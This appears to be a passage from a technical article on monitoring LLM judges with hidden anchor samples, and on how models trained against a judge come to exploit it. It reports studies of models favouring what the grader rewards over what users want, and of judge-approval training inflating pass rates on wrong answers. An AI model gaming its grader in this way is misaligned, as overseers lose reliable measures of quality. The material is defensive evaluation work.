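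### Hiding, guarding and rotating the anchors

Hidden interleaving is the equivalent of a blind sample. The team gives each anchor an ordinary request number and submits it at a random time through the same queue as live traffic. Only a separate monitoring system records which numbers belong to anchors. Anchors and live outputs are then much more likely to go through the same model version, prompt, parser and servers, and staff can't easily single out the anchors for a rerun.

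The extra calls cost little, because 200 anchors a day add only 0.2% to the calls of a grader that scores 100,000 outputs. Keeping the anchors out of later processes takes more work. The team has to remove their scores from product statistics and make sure that a safety classifier's flag on a hidden anchor doesn't lead to a suspended account or an investigation. Old dates and file names can also reveal that an item is an anchor, but if the team updates them, it has to check that the human label still applies.

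A private anchor set is less likely to end up in training data. The team keeps the texts out of public repositories and stores the labels separately, since the judge needs only the text. If the judge is hosted, its provider still receives the texts, so the team has to check whether the contract lets the provider train on them. Keeping the set private also means that outsiders can't check the labels and other teams can't compare their graders on the same items.

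Rotation limits the damage from a leak but requires new labels, and each replacement adds some error to long-term comparisons. It also allows a test for leaks, which compares the judge's agreement with human labels on old and new anchors. If the judge agrees on 94% of 200 old anchors but only 88% of 200 new ones of similar difficulty, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, so the 6-point gap is suspicious but could be chance. With 400 of each, the standard error is 2.0 points, and the same gap is unlikely to be chance. The same raters should label both groups under the same guidelines, since the gap may otherwise come from differences in labelling.

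### Models that adapt to their grader

Hiding the anchors doesn't help if the outputs change in response to the grader. Unlike a blood sample in an analyser, a model trained on a grader's scores adapts to the grader, because training reinforces whatever the grader scores highly, including outputs it overrates.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several points in one reinforcement learning run and taught each version that its grader would reward one behaviour while its users or developers wanted another. They then observed which behaviour each version chose. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. The run had no safety training, so the result may not carry over fully to models that people use.

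The effect on scores can be large. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems. Each model wrote several answers to a problem and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training then made the answers it had accepted more likely. Zhou kept accuracy low by having the models answer with little reasoning. A separate check compared each final answer with the correct one but was not used in training. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

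| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Wrong answers the original, frozen judge accepted | 65% | 89% |

The last row comes from a subset of 128 problems. The model had become no better at mathematics, but its wrong answers had become more convincing. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the judge's pass rate did not inflate, so rewarding the judge's approval had caused the inflation.

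Judges from other companies had the same weakness. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, though neither was used in the training. A panel that accepted an answer only if all three judges agreed still passed 55% of the wrong ones. Adding a second grader therefore protects less against this problem than against a fault that only one grader has.

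The gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a more accurate model leaves less room for inflation. When Zhou let the models reason normally, accuracy was 76% to 88%, and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. With a Gemma model, scores became inflated in only three of five training runs.

Judge scores can become inflated even without training. In a coding experiment, Zhou picked the judge's highest-rated program from 16 candidates for each problem. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share of programs that worked barely changed (27% to 29%). A team that tries many prompts or model versions and keeps the one with the highest judge score does a milder version of this. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an automatic optimiser raised a system's score from 23.1% to 80.0% without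 any real improvement.

### Why the anchors still pass

Suppose Zhou had stored 200 wrong answers from before the training as anchors. The frozen judge would have accepted about 130 of them both before and after the training. The judge gives the same text the same score, so by definition it hasn't drifted, and a control chart would correctly show no change. But it accepts 89% of the wrong answers the model now produces, so its pass rate is a much weaker measure of quality.

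Training a model against the judge is worse than an ordinary change in traffic because it favours texts that the judge scores too highly. A new group of users may bring texts that the judge misreads in either direction, so some of the errors will cancel out. Replacing the anchors every few months helps only if the new ones include recent outputs from the trained model.

In Zhou's experiments, the most effective fix was to make the judge write down its own answer before using the one it was grading. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer. A version of the judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer also prevented the inflation when used as the training reward. This approach works only if the judge can solve the problem (it made the smallest judge worse at grading code) and the two answers are easy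 to compare. It is not yet clear how to apply it to a judge that scores helpfulness or tone.

For those tasks, the team needs human labels on fresh outputs from the current model. It can then compare how often the judge passes bad outputs in the fresh sample and among the anchors. One hundred bad outputs in each group are enough to detect a difference as large as 65% versus 89%, since the standard error of the difference is about 6 points. Detecting smaller differences requires many more. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* also recommends keeping one measure that doesn't depend on a judge. For a coding assistant, this could be the share of programs that pass tests withheld from the model.

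The team also has to keep these checks out of training and tuning. If it keeps choosing the model version that scores best on the human-labelled sample, it will gradually select for that sample's errors as well. Once a sample has influenced several such choices, the team should move it to the training data and label a new one for monitoring.
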